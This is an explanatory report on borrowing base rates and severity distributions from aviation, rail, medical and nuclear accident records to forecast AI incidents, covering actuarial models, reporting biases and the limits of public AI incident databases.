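# Using accident records from aviation, rail, medicine and nuclear power to forecast AI incidents

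## Base rates, severity distributions and why AI forecasters borrow them

Airlines, railways, hospitals and nuclear power operators have kept accident records for decades. Insurers, engineers and regulators use these records to estimate how often accidents will happen and how much harm they will do. AI systems have a shorter and patchier record, so some forecasters borrow an accident rate or a distribution of harms from a sector such as aviation or medicine and use it as evidence about AI. The ideas behind this approach come mostly from insurance mathematics and safety engineering.

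An *incident* is an event in which a system caused harm or, under broader definitions, could have caused it. For example, a pan of oil catches fire and scorches the kitchen wall. An *accident* is an incident whose harm passes a threshold that the recording body sets, such as a death or a certain amount of damage. A *near miss* is an event that could have become an accident but caused no serious harm, such as when the oil starts to smoke and the cook takes it off the heat before it ignites.

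Record-keepers define accidents and incidents differently. According to *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025), aviation databases reserve "accident" for serious damage or casualties and use "incident" for precursors and near misses. AI has no settled usage. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compare existing definitions and find that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, includes "near harm" events, while the OECD's definition requires actual harm. A rate computed under the OECD's definition will therefore be lower than one computed under the database's, even for the same system in the same year.

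*Exposure* is the amount of use over which somebody counts incidents, such as the number of dinners a household cooks. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines it for AI as the opportunity for harm to occur. The *base rate* is the number of incidents per unit of exposure, such as one pan fire per 20,000 dinners (an invented figure). A *reference class* is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar enough to the new case to inform a forecast. For a family moving into a new flat, it might include fires in other flats with gas hobs but not fires in restaurants. A *severity distribution* gives the probabilities of different amounts of harm once an incident has happened. For example, of a hundred pan fires, perhaps ninety ruin the pan, nine ruin the kitchen and one burns down the house.

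### The frequency-and-severity model

Insurers routinely multiply the frequency of claims by their average cost to get the expected loss per unit of exposure. *Basic Ratemaking* (Werner and Modlin, 2016), a textbook for actuaries, gives the example of an insurer with 2,000,000 units of exposure (in home insurance, one unit is one house insured for one year) and 100,000 claims. The frequency is 5%. If the claims cost $300 million in total, the average claim costs $3,000, and the expected loss per unit of exposure is 5% of $3,000, or $150.

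The general version is the collective risk model, which an online actuarial textbook sets out in its chapter *Aggregate Loss Models*. Write T for the exposure, λ for the base rate and N for the number of incidents that occur, which is random. Each incident causes a random harm X, so the total harm is

S = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

and, with μ for the mean of X,

expected harm = T × λ × μ.

The usual choice for N is the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of events that happen independently at a constant rate. Its mean and variance are both Tλ. The variance of the total harm, which measures how much the total varies from one period to the next, is then Tλ times the mean of X². Because X is squared, a few very large harms can account for nearly all of the variance while adding little to the mean.

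The model also gives the chance of a disaster. Suppose a forecaster cares about incidents that do more harm than some amount x. Only a fraction P(X > x) of incidents are that bad (this fraction is the *exceedance probability*), so they arrive at the lower rate λ × P(X > x), and

chance of at least one incident worse than x = 1 − exp(−T × λ × P(X > x)).

These forecasts rest on assumptions that are often false. One is that incidents are independent, so that an incident today makes another tomorrow neither more nor less likely. If a system averages ten independent incidents a year, a year with none comes about once in 22,000 years. If the incidents instead come from faulty software updates, averaging one a year and each causing ten incidents at once, the expected number is still ten, but more than a third of years have none. A clean first year is then very weak evidence of safety. *The Role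 of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where the dependence comes from an adversary. An attacker whose first hundred phishing messages fail to get past an AI filter learns from them when writing the next one, so a model that treats every attempt as independent will understate the chance of an eventual breach.

The rate must also be stable for the model to work. Actuaries do not assume this even in home insurance. Werner and Modlin list inflation and changes in the law, operations and the mix of customers among the reasons to restate old figures before using them. The problem is worse for AI because a developer can replace the system that produced last year's incidents with a more capable one.

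The severity distribution must also stay the same from incident to incident and not depend on how many incidents there are. This assumption lets an analyst study frequency and severity separately. In the textbook's example, an insurer that accepts riskier customers may see more claims of the same size, while inflation makes claims larger but not more common. Under the same assumption, a forecaster can take a rate from one sector and a severity distribution from another. But frequency and severity can change together. An AI agent with wider access to a company's systems might fail less often than its predecessor but do more damage each time, and a forecaster who updated only the rate would report an improvement.

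Even where every assumption holds, the forecaster still has to estimate λ and the distribution of X. Heckman and Meyers, in *The Calculation of Aggregate Loss Distributions*, name the uncertainty of these parameters as one of the model's main drawbacks. A forecaster who takes the true rate to be ten incidents a year expects the same number of incidents as one who thinks it is equally likely to be five or fifteen. But the second should allow for much worse years, because the variance of their count is 35 instead of 10.

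### Why the mean is not enough

Imagine a scooter-hire firm and a ferry line that each average ten incidents a year. Every scooter incident injures two people. On the ferry line, 999 of every 1,000 incidents injure one passenger, and the other injures 1,001. Both severity distributions have a mean of two injuries per incident.

| | Scooters | Ferry |
|---|---|---|
| Expected incidents per year | 10 | 10 |
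| Mean injuries per incident | 2 | 2 |
| Expected injuries per year | 20 | 20 |
| Standard deviation of yearly injuries | 6 | 100 |
| Chance of an incident with over 1,000 injuries, in one year | 0 | 1.0% |
| The same, in ten years | 0 | 9.5% |

These two businesses have the same expected harm, but a hospital planning its emergency capacity or an insurer deciding how much capital to hold would treat them very differently.

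The ferry would also look better than it is. There is a 95% chance that five years pass without the disaster, and in those years the line records about ten injuries a year, half of its true average. Anyone estimating harm from that record alone would rank the ferry as twice as safe as the scooters. More careful record-keeping would not help, since the missing information is about an event that has not happened yet. (Real severity distributions are less lumpy than this one. Where very large events are common enough to matter, analysts often use a Pareto distribution.)

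In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) define risk as a set of triplets, each consisting of a scenario, its probability and its consequence. They object to the common formula "probability times consequence" because it equates a rare catastrophe with a frequent nuisance. "A single number is not a big enough concept", they write, and they instead treat risk as the whole curve that shows the chance of exceeding each amount of damage. They argue that even one curve is not enough, because the analyst is unsure which curve is right and should therefore present a family of them.

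### Why AI forecasters look to other sectors

Like the ferry, AI has a short record with few severe events. Sidhu and colleagues note that in 2024 the OECD still called "AI incident" an emerging term. Forecasters can learn something about common, minor failures from a few years of data, but very little about harms that might come once in fifty years, which many forecasts are about.

Exposure is mostly unknown as well. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count of AI incidents depends on how readily people report incidents, how much they use the systems, and how often a given amount of use does harm. In the notation above, the recorded count is roughly a reporting fraction times T times λ. If the count doubles, any one of the three may have doubled, and for most kinds of AI harm the data on deployment and use that would show which do not exist or are not public. Abraham, Chen and colleagues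 (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, treat driverless cars as a rare exception, because California requires companies testing them to report collisions and also has figures for the miles driven.

AI systems also change quickly. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) warn that improvements in the underlying technology can suddenly shift the probabilities of harm. Such shifts make older AI incident records outdated, so forecasters have reason to look to other fields for evidence, but they have equally good reason to doubt that a rate from another field will hold for long.

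An alternative to borrowing base rates is to ask experts, which Touzet and colleagues recommend doing under formal protocols where data are sparse. But Jackson and colleagues observe that experts struggle to give informed estimates when they have no earlier data to calibrate on. A borrowed base rate gives them somewhere to start. Sidhu and colleagues describe incident forecasting as established practice in fields including aviation, shipping and epidemiology but nascent in AI, and they list which methods can carry over among the field's open problems.

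Borrowing a rate in this way is a top-down method because it starts from how often whole systems have failed. Probabilistic risk assessment works bottom-up, from scenarios and component failures, and the 1975 Reactor Safety Study was its first large-scale use. In the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the analyst picks an outcome to prevent, such as damage to the reactor core, and lists the events that could set it off, such as a broken cooling pipe. The analyst then estimates how often each event happens and which combinations of further failures would lead to core damage. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years (an invented figure), and the chance that the safety systems then fail is 1 in 10,000, this path contributes one case of core damage per 10 million reactor-years. The analyst adds up all such paths, and can do so even if no reactor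 has ever melted down. Analysts still need records, because they break a fault tree, as the Commission defines it, into smaller parts until they reach components or operator actions with known failure rates. Engineers often call fault trees "top-down" because they start from the failure and work back to causes, but here the terms describe where the numbers come from. Large AI models have no pumps and valves with known failure rates, and Jackson and colleagues doubt that anyone can list their failure modes in advance. Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, think the approach can still be adapted, pointing to its use in other industries where historical data were limited. A persistent weakness is that analysts can miss scenarios. Kaplan and Garrick propose an "other" category for these, but somebody must still estimate its probability. A top-down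 rate includes unforeseen accidents that happened in the sector that kept the record, but it leaves out any kind of failure that AI has and that sector never had.

A top-down forecaster has to decide what to borrow and how far to trust it. The forecaster could borrow a base rate, a severity distribution, or both. Each comes with a reference class and a unit of exposure that may not have an obvious counterpart in AI, as with flights and chatbots. To decide how far to trust the borrowed record, it helps to use Kaplan and Garrick's distinction between frequency, which can be measured by counting, and probability, which expresses a state of knowledge. Aviation's accident rate is a frequency. How strongly it bears on an AI system is a judgement, which a forecaster can express as a *similarity weight* between 0 and 1. With a weight of 0.1, a record of fifty accidents in ten million hours counts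 as if it were five accidents in one million hours. The rate is the same, but there is much less evidence for it, so a few years of direct experience with the AI system can outweigh it sooner.

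## How aviation, rail and medicine compile their records

A forecaster who uses an accident rate from another field relies on its compilers' decisions about what to count, who must report, and how to measure use. Aviation, rail and medicine make these decisions differently, and in medicine the choice of method can change a count by a factor of ten or more.

### Aviation

*Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2024), published by ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, defines an accident by what happens between the first person boarding for a flight and the last one leaving. An event qualifies if somebody dies or is seriously injured from being in the aircraft, from contact with it or from its jet blast. It also qualifies if the aircraft goes missing or suffers damage that affects how it flies and would normally need a major repair. A death counts if it occurs within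 thirty days. Serious injuries include those that need more than 48 hours in hospital and any fracture except a simple one of a finger, toe or nose, so a flight attendant breaking an ankle in turbulence is an accident even if the aircraft lands undamaged. Annex 13 excludes natural deaths, self-inflicted injuries and damage confined to a single engine.

National law usually requires the airline to report the event. In the United States, for example, the operator must notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately. The country where the accident happened must investigate it and notify the operator's country and the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built. It must also notify ICAO if the aircraft is a jet or weighs more than 2,250 kg. For aircraft above that weight, investigators send a preliminary report within thirty days and later send a data report to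 ADREP, ICAO's accident reporting system. According to IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, the data report contains the class of occurrence, the date and place, the aircraft model, the phase of flight, and codes for the type of event.

If the aircraft had instead come within a few metres of another one and nobody had been hurt, the event would be a *serious incident*, meaning one whose circumstances indicate a high probability of an accident. ICAO notes that an accident and a serious incident differ only in the result. Countries must also investigate serious incidents if the aircraft weighs more than 2,250 kg. Counts of serious incidents depend more on opinion than counts of accidents do, because somebody has to judge how probable the accident was, whereas a fracture shows up on an X-ray.

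The investigators must be independent of the aviation regulator, and their only purpose is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame. ICAO acknowledges that some investigations have ended early or been passed to other organisations, so that the final report came late or never. It has tightened the rules in response, and the changes apply from November 2028 (Thormodsson, *Update from ICAO Accident Investigation Section*, 2026). IATA, the airlines' trade association, puts a growing number of accidents in a catch-all category because their final reports are missing or incomplete (*2025 Full Year Accident Update*, 2026). The total number of accidents is still usable, but a breakdown by cause is less so.

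IATA would not count the broken ankle. Its definition requires a death or major structural damage, and the damage must cost more than $1 million or 10% of the aircraft's insured value, whichever is lower, unless the aircraft is a total loss. For 2025, ICAO counted 85 accidents and IATA counted 51, although they also cover somewhat different sets of flights.

Aviation usually measures exposure in flights. IATA takes its flight numbers mainly from OAG, a company that compiles airline schedules, and revises them as better data arrive. IATA's *2024 Full Year Accident Update* (2025) gave 46 accidents in 40.6 million flights, or 1.13 per million. A year later, IATA revised the 2024 figures to 54 accidents in 37.9 million flights, or 1.42 per million. These revisions alone raised the rate by a quarter. About two-thirds of the rise came from the higher accident count, after IATA had revised its definition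 of an accident and its data, and the rest came from the lower flight count.

Aviation investigators grade injuries as fatal, serious or minor, and damage from "destroyed" down to "none". IATA adds the full-loss equivalent, which is the share of people on board who died. An accident that kills half of them scores 0.5 whether the aircraft carried ten people or three hundred. This is useful for estimating a passenger's chance of dying on a flight, but forecasting total harm requires the number of deaths.

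The Aviation Safety Reporting System collects events that often fall below all these thresholds. NASA has run it for the US aviation regulator, the FAA, since 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew voluntarily send in roughly 100,000 reports a year, and NASA removes the names. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, though not for accidents or crimes. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, explain that such a system needs to be separate from enforcement because people will not report their mistakes to an agency that might fine them.

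The system grew out of a crash in December 1974. A TWA crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood what "cleared for the approach" allowed them to do, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn other airlines.

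A single report like United's can show that an instruction is ambiguous, but not how often crews misread it, because crews don't report every misreading. NASA therefore warns users not to infer from its database how common a problem is. The number of reports is at best a lower limit on the number of events, and even its trend can mislead. Pilots who know that a controller saw their mistake have more reason to claim the waiver, so better radar monitoring could increase the number of reports even in a year when pilots made fewer mistakes.

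### Rail

The EU's member states count *significant accidents*. Eurostat's *Railway safety statistics in the EU* (2025) defines these as accidents that involve a moving rail vehicle and kill or seriously injure somebody, do significant damage, or disrupt traffic extensively. Accidents in workshops and depots are excluded. EU law defines significant damage as at least €150,000 and extensive disruption as the closure of a main line for at least six hours. A railway injury is serious if it requires more than 24 hours in hospital. A passenger who breaks a wrist and goes home the same evening is therefore counted as seriously injured in aviation but not in rail.

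Rail companies report accidents to a national safety authority, and member states must by law send a set of *common safety indicators* to the EU Agency for Railways. The indicators cover accidents by type, deaths and injuries by category of person, and warning signs such as broken rails and trains that pass a stop signal. They also include the number of train-kilometres, so accident rates can be calculated from the same data. Independent investigations are required mainly for collisions and derailments that cause at least one death, five serious injuries or €2 million of damage. Most of the 1,507 significant accidents in 2024 were of other kinds, with 815 involving people struck by a moving train and a further 345 happening at level crossings.

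The EU series on railway accidents is comparable only from 2010. Before then, Belgium, Poland and Slovakia generally reported all their accidents, not just significant ones. In a series that starts earlier, part of the apparent improvement in safety comes from this change in reporting.

How suicides are counted matters more than any of this. Eurostat records 750 deaths in railway accidents in 2024 and lists 2,357 suicides separately. Counting both would quadruple the death toll. The two groups are hard to tell apart because 492 of the 750 people killed in accidents were on the tracks without permission, and an official has to decide in each case whether the person meant to die. If officials classed one suicide in ten as an accident, accident deaths would rise by nearly a third.

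The unit of exposure can also decide whether a year looks safe or dangerous. Between 2019 and 2020, rail deaths in the EU fell by 14%, but the pandemic almost halved passenger travel, so deaths per passenger-kilometre rose by more than half. The rate per train-kilometre looked much less alarming, because many trains still ran with few passengers. Train-kilometres are the better unit for most of these deaths, since a trespasser's risk depends on how many trains pass, not on how full they are. Eurostat ranks countries by deaths per thousand kilometres of track, so a line with ten trains a day counts as the same exposure as a line of equal length with three hundred.

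The rail industry has its own database, which draws on infrastructure companies in Europe, Asia-Pacific and North America. The International Union of Railways (UIC, 2025) received data from 33 companies but based its trend on the 30 that contributed every year from 2020 to 2024, because otherwise each new contributor would look like an increase in accidents.

Rail bodies often combine deaths and injuries into one number. Britain's industry uses *fatalities and weighted injuries*, which counts a death as 1, a major injury as 0.1 and a minor injury as 0.005. In a hypothetical year with 10 deaths, 200 major injuries and 5,000 minor ones, the total is 10 + 20 + 25 = 55. If staff then report twice as many minor injuries only because they are more willing to report them, the total rises to 80, although the railway is as safe as before. Deaths are the most reliable part of the record, but they make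 up less than a fifth of the original total.

UIC has a more elaborate index, in which each accident scores

((victim category × number-of-victims coefficient) + accident type) × responsibility.

The index gives a passenger's death a victim category of 8 and a derailment an accident type of 7, and it doubles the score if the cause lies within the railway. The coefficient for the number of victims is capped at 5, which applies to any accident with more than five victims. A derailment that kills six passengers through the railway's own fault thus scores ((8 × 5) + 7) × 2 = 94, the same as one that kills 79, the number who died at Santiago de Compostela in 2013. Nobody could recover a severity distribution from these scores, though the index may be useful to a safety manager who does not want one disaster to outweigh all other accidents.

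### Medicine

Suppose a patient receives too much morphine after surgery, begins to breathe dangerously slowly, and recovers when a nurse gives the antidote, naloxone. The nurse may file an incident report, but most hospitals make this voluntary for such an event. If nobody files one, someone who later reads the patient's chart can still find the event there.

Reading whole charts is slow, so reviewers often use a *trigger tool*, a list of clues that something may have gone wrong, such as the use of naloxone, an unplanned return to the operating theatre or a sudden drop in haemoglobin. In the widely used Global Trigger Tool, two reviewers, usually nurses, independently search each chart for triggers for up to twenty minutes. A doctor then confirms whether the patient suffered harm and grades it from E (temporary harm that needed treatment) to I (death). The reviewers pick charts at random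 from all admissions, so the exposure is known from the start.

*'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater Than Previously Measured* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compares three methods of finding adverse events (harms from medical care) in the same 795 patients at three leading US hospitals. Together the methods found 393 adverse events. The trigger tool found 354 of these, automated checks on the hospitals' billing codes found 35, and voluntary reports found four.

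Three other studies tested voluntary reports against a second method on the same patients. *Identifying Adverse Drug Events* (Jha, Kuperman and colleagues, 1998) compared these reports with chart review and a computer program that searched records for warning signs. *Sensitivity of Routine System for Reporting Patient Safety Incidents in an NHS Hospital* (Sari, Sheldon and colleagues, 2007) used a review of the charts of 1,006 admissions at an English hospital. In *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the US health department's Office of Inspector General asked hospitals whether anyone had reported harms that doctors had already found in the charts of Medicare patients.

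| Study | Events found | Found by voluntary reports |
|---|---|---|
| Classen and colleagues | 393 adverse events | 4 (1%) |
| Jha and colleagues | 617 adverse drug events | 23 (4%) |
| Inspector General | 293 harms | 14% |
| Sari and colleagues | 324 incidents, harmful or not | 54 (17%) |

Voluntary reports missed between 83% and 99% of the events. No single multiplier would correct for this, because the right one would be about 6 for the English hospital and about 98 for the three hospitals in Classen's study. Serious harm did not reliably prompt a report either. In the English study, the reporting system picked up six of the 110 admissions in which an incident harmed the patient. One reason may be that staff did not think of the events as something to report, which is the explanation hospital managers gave for about three-fifths of the harms in the Inspector General's study.

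Chart review also misses events. In the English study, it found 303 of the 324 known incidents, the reporting system found 54, and both found 33. Chart review therefore caught 33 of the 54 reported incidents, or 61%. If it caught the same share of all incidents, the true number was about 303 ÷ 0.61, or roughly 500, and the two methods together missed a third of them. This estimate assumes that an incident's chance of appearing in the chart is unrelated to whether it was reported. If obvious incidents are more likely to turn up in both places, the true number is higher. Chart review caught a smaller share in the study by Jha and colleagues, where it detected 398 adverse drug events but only 76 of the 275 that the computer detected.

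In *The Safety of Inpatient Health Care* (2023), Bates, Levine and colleagues had nurses and doctors review 2,809 admissions to 11 Massachusetts hospitals in 2018, and found an adverse event in 23.6% of them. The figure was about a third in Classen's study and 3.7% in the Harvard Medical Practice Study, which reviewed some 30,000 New York admissions from 1984. The Harvard reviewers counted only harm that prolonged the patient's stay or left a disability at discharge, while the later reviewers also counted milder harm, so the higher rates don't show that hospitals became several times more dangerous. The morphine patient, who needed an antidote but might have gone home on time, would be counted only in the newer studies.

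In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) blame voluntary reporting in healthcare for missing incidents and for data that analysts cannot compare. Medical device records still have problems even though some reporting is mandatory. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of device failures in a public database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions within thirty days of hearing of them. Hospitals have a narrower duty, and doctors and patients may report voluntarily. A report requires only a reasonable suspicion that the device contributed to the incident, and the FDA does not verify most reports.

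The FDA warns that nobody can calculate a rate from MAUDE alone, because some reports are missing and the database does not show how often people use a device. Until 2019 the FDA also let some manufacturers send summaries to a separate database that was closed to the public, so outsiders could not see how incomplete MAUDE was. In *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused by Scores of Medical Devices*, Jewett (2019) found that in 2016 MAUDE held 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, while the closed database held nearly 10,000 reports of stapler malfunctions.

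### Deaths from medical error

Published estimates of how many Americans die each year from medical error differ by a factor of more than fifty, even though death is about as clear a threshold as a record can have. The disagreement is about what it means for an error to have caused a death.

Hayward and Hofer (2001), in *Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors*, show that estimates of preventable deaths depend heavily on what reviewers are asked. They had 14 doctors review 111 deaths at seven US veterans' hospitals. The doctors rated 22.7% of the deaths as at least possibly preventable with the best care, but only 6.0% as probably or definitely preventable. When they also considered how ill the patients had been, they estimated that 0.5% would have lived another three months in good mental condition. The highest of these estimates is 45 times the lowest. When one doctor rated a death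 as probably or definitely preventable, the next doctor to review it was slightly more likely to call it definitely not preventable than to agree.

| What counts | Source | US deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from treatment is the underlying cause on the death certificate | Sunshine and colleagues | about 4,600 |
| Better care would have prevented the death, and the patient had more than three months to live | Rodwin and colleagues | up to 7,150 |
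| Better care would have prevented the death | Rodwin and colleagues | 22,165 |
| A preventable adverse event led to the death, in records from 1984 and 1992 | Institute of Medicine | 44,000–98,000 |
| An adverse event led to the death, with preventability mostly inferred from adverse events in general | Makary and Daniel | 251,454 |

The highest of these figures comes from Makary and Daniel (2016), whose *Medical Error—the Third Leading Cause of Death in the US* was widely covered in the press. They combined death rates from four earlier studies, including one by Classen and colleagues, and applied the result to all 35 million US hospital admissions in 2013. Shojania and Dixon-Woods (2017), in *Estimating Deaths Due to Medical Error*, object that the earlier studies were not designed to measure preventable deaths. Three of the four contained only 35 deaths between them. The total would also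 mean that error causes about a third of all deaths in US hospitals, which is hard to reconcile with studies that review hospital deaths to determine which were preventable. Rodwin, Bilan and colleagues (2020) pooled such studies in *Rate of Preventable Mortality in Hospitalized Patients* and estimated that 3.1% of hospital deaths were preventable.

The lower figures have problems too. *Association of Adverse Effects of Medical Treatment With Mortality in the United States* (Sunshine, Meo and colleagues, 2019) relied on death certificates, and a doctor who signs one may not know of an error or may not want to record it. The Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (2000) scaled up two regional studies that were already several years old. Studies that start from deaths seem the best guide to how many patients better care would have saved, which is what most people want to know, and they point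 to tens of thousands or fewer.

The data from Bates and colleagues make the same point on a small scale. They found seven deaths from adverse events and judged one of them preventable. Applied to 35 million admissions, seven deaths become about 88,000 a year and one becomes about 13,000. (Neither is a serious national estimate, since a single further preventable death would have doubled the second.)

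Aviation avoids most of this difficulty because passengers would almost certainly have survived the day if the aircraft had not crashed. Investigators can therefore count deaths under Annex 13 without deciding whether anyone made a mistake. Hospital patients are already ill, so a reviewer has to judge what would have happened with better care. Reviewers face the same problem with an AI system that gives medical advice or talks to people in distress. A forecaster who borrows a death rate for such a system needs to know which of the definitions above was used to calculate it.

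### What a record needs to give a base rate

To convert a recorded count into a base rate, an analyst must know the fraction of events reported and the exposure, and must be sure that the definition of an event did not change during the period counted.

Events that meet the threshold for recording should be hard to miss. A death or a destroyed aircraft leaves evidence that many people see, while a "high probability of an accident" may be apparent only to the crew. Someone should be required to report these events, so that the count does not depend on goodwill or fear of punishment. Exposure should be known, in a unit that fits how the harm occurs. Definitions should stay the same, or compilers should at least restate older figures when the definitions change, as IATA does.

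| Record | Threshold | Duty to report | Exposure | Stable definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annex 13 accidents | Clear | Yes | Flights | Mostly; some remotely piloted aircraft joined in November 2026 |
| NASA's voluntary reports | Reporter's choice | No | None that matches | No fixed definition |
| EU significant accidents | Clear, except for suicides | Yes | Train-kilometres | Since 2010 |
| Hospital incident reports | Staff judgement | Mostly no | Admissions | Vary between hospitals |
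| Trigger-tool reviews | Reviewers' judgement | Not needed | Admissions | Vary between studies |
| MAUDE | Suspicion | Only for companies and hospitals | Unknown | Public coverage changed in 2019 |

Analysts can sometimes compensate when a record fails one condition. Trigger-tool reviews don't need a duty to report because the reviewers choose the charts themselves, and a random sample of a few thousand admissions gives a better estimate of the rate than a million volunteered reports. Analysts can also measure the reporting fraction separately. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA's reporting systems capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, with at least ten other sources supplementing the main one. An analyst can divide the count by 0.91 to estimate the actual number of collisions, but only for the years in which the 91% figure holds. If the fraction had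 been 50% ten years earlier (an invented figure), the number of reports would have risen by 82% even if the number of collisions had stayed the same.

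## What AI incident records contain and what they miss

For direct evidence about AI incidents, forecasters mostly use three public databases: the AI Incident Database (AIID), the OECD's monitor, and the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository. All three draw mainly on news reports. Nobody is required to report to them and none records exposure (how much AI systems are used), so they resemble a hospital's voluntary incident reports more than aviation's accident record.

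### The databases and their counts

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database (AIID), usually a news story but sometimes an official notice, and editors group the reports about one event under a single incident number. Two entries from November 2026 each count as one incident: a driverless bus in Japan that hit a stone wall without hurting anyone, and a romance scam in Taiwan whose operators allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people. The newest incident number that month was 1828, up from 1618 at the end of July.

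Editors often add incidents long after they happened. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists 148 incidents that entered the database between May and July 2026. One of them, the failure of an earthquake warning system in Turkey, happened in February 2023. At least 15 concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports of manipulated videos around an election there and worked backwards through the local press. Atherton warns that such clusters partly reflect what the editors were researching and do not measure how often harm occurred. Atherton's February 2026 roundup listed 108 new incidents for the previous three months, and the rise to 148 may likewise only mean that editors did more work.

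The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is mostly automated. Software groups news articles about the same event, and a language model classifies the event as an "incident", in which harm occurred, or a "hazard", in which harm could plausibly occur. In early December 2026 the monitor held about 19,565 incidents and hazards combined. Hazards include near misses, such as an AI-enabled attack on Greek ministries that security staff stopped, but they also include public statements. Six of the nine entries dated 2 December were hazards, and one of these was Elon Musk's warning in interviews that AI could lead to human extinction, which the model classified as physical harm (death).

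The monitor's total has also been growing faster. OECD figures put it at about 17,629 in mid-September, so it grew by more than 700 entries a month in the autumn. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* gives an average of about 330 a month for 2025. Much of the growth could come from journalists writing more about AI, since the OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news.

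AIAAIC's editors curate entries by hand, as AIID's do, and also accept events that only potentially cause harm. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined all three databases. They first removed OECD entries in which no harm had occurred or AI had played no part, then merged records of the same event, treating a later lawsuit as part of the original incident. This left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026. AIID and AIAAIC together supplied 2,872 of them, and the other 6,129 appeared only in the OECD's monitor.

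AIID held fewer than 1,700 incidents at the time, so AIAAIC must have contributed more than a thousand that AIID lacked. The English hospital study used the overlap between chart review and staff reports to estimate what both had missed. The same calculation would fail here because all three databases rely on news coverage, so an incident that no journalist covers will usually be absent from all of them.

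| Record | How events enter | Events without harm | Latest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Public submissions, human editors | Near harm | Incident number 1828 (November 2026) |
| OECD monitor | Automated search of the news | Hazards, including warnings | About 19,565 (December 2026) |
| AIAAIC | Public submissions, human editors | Potential harm | 2,872 together with AIID, without duplicates (September 2026) |
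| Allmendinger and colleagues | All three, screened and merged | None | 9,001 (September 2026) |

### The MIT tracker and its severity scale

The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its incidents from AIID and uses a language model to classify each one by cause and type of risk and rate its severity, based on the AIID reports. MIT finds that about half of the incidents were intentional and that the largest group involves malicious actors, mostly committing fraud and scams. A forecaster who borrows a rate of equipment failures from rail or aviation should therefore exclude the intentional incidents when comparing that rate with AIID.

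MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* has 13 categories of harm, including physical harm, property damage, financial loss and human rights violations. Ten come from a framework by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. MIT added psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's ability to know what is true) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. The model rates each incident in every category on five levels, from Negligible to Catastrophic. For example, a fake kidnapping call in a cloned voice might get a middling rating for financial loss, a higher one for psychological harm, and Negligible for the other eleven.

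One incident can score in several categories, so adding up the categories counts some incidents more than once. The "negligible" rating covers both trivial harm and no reported harm, so the ratings can't separate near misses from minor incidents. MIT also warns that the scale leaves out diffuse harms that build up over many events, such as job losses. The levels are only ranks, so fitting a severity distribution to them requires first deciding how much harm each level represents.

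A small check suggests that the ratings are also imprecise. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated ten incidents in the ten original categories, giving 100 pairs of ratings. Their agreement scored 0.31 on weighted *kappa* (κ), which is 0 when raters agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. A score of 0.31 is conventionally considered only "fair". Several language models agreed with the experts' final consensus at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other, and MIT concludes that automated rating is viable. That seems reasonable for sorting thousands of reports, but because the experts often disagreed, matching their level of agreement is weak evidence that the ratings are reliable enough for data about rare catastrophes.

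MIT notes that language models sometimes invent details and that their ratings can bunch in a narrow part of a scale. Bunching would matter most at the top of the scale, where a few ratings determine how heavy the tail looks. MIT plans to rate the whole database again with a newer model, which should at least keep old and new ratings comparable.

Users can also pick the wrong scale. Abraham and colleagues tried using a national-security impact rating to measure the severity of 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles. Of these, 33 were rated Negligible, 39 Minor and three Substantial. None were rated Severe, although the set included the fatal Tesla crash of 2016 and the fatal Uber crash of 2018. They conclude that the rating measures regulatory or societal impact rather than injuries.

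### How news coverage distorts the counts

Booth (2026) reported in *TIME* that AI incidents in AIID rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. Changes in press coverage could account for some of this. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, describes two biases in AIID. Public interest in AI makes journalists report more incidents, but they may stop covering ordinary ones as AI becomes routine. Forecasters cannot assume that these biases cancel out. AIID's figures for earlier years also keep changing, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*.

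Aviation shows that press coverage can be a misleading guide to accident trends. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a project to combine official accident records, cites a study of press coverage between 1996 and 2017, which found that news attention per fatal accident rose while such accidents became less frequent. An analyst relying only on newspapers could have concluded that flying was becoming more dangerous.

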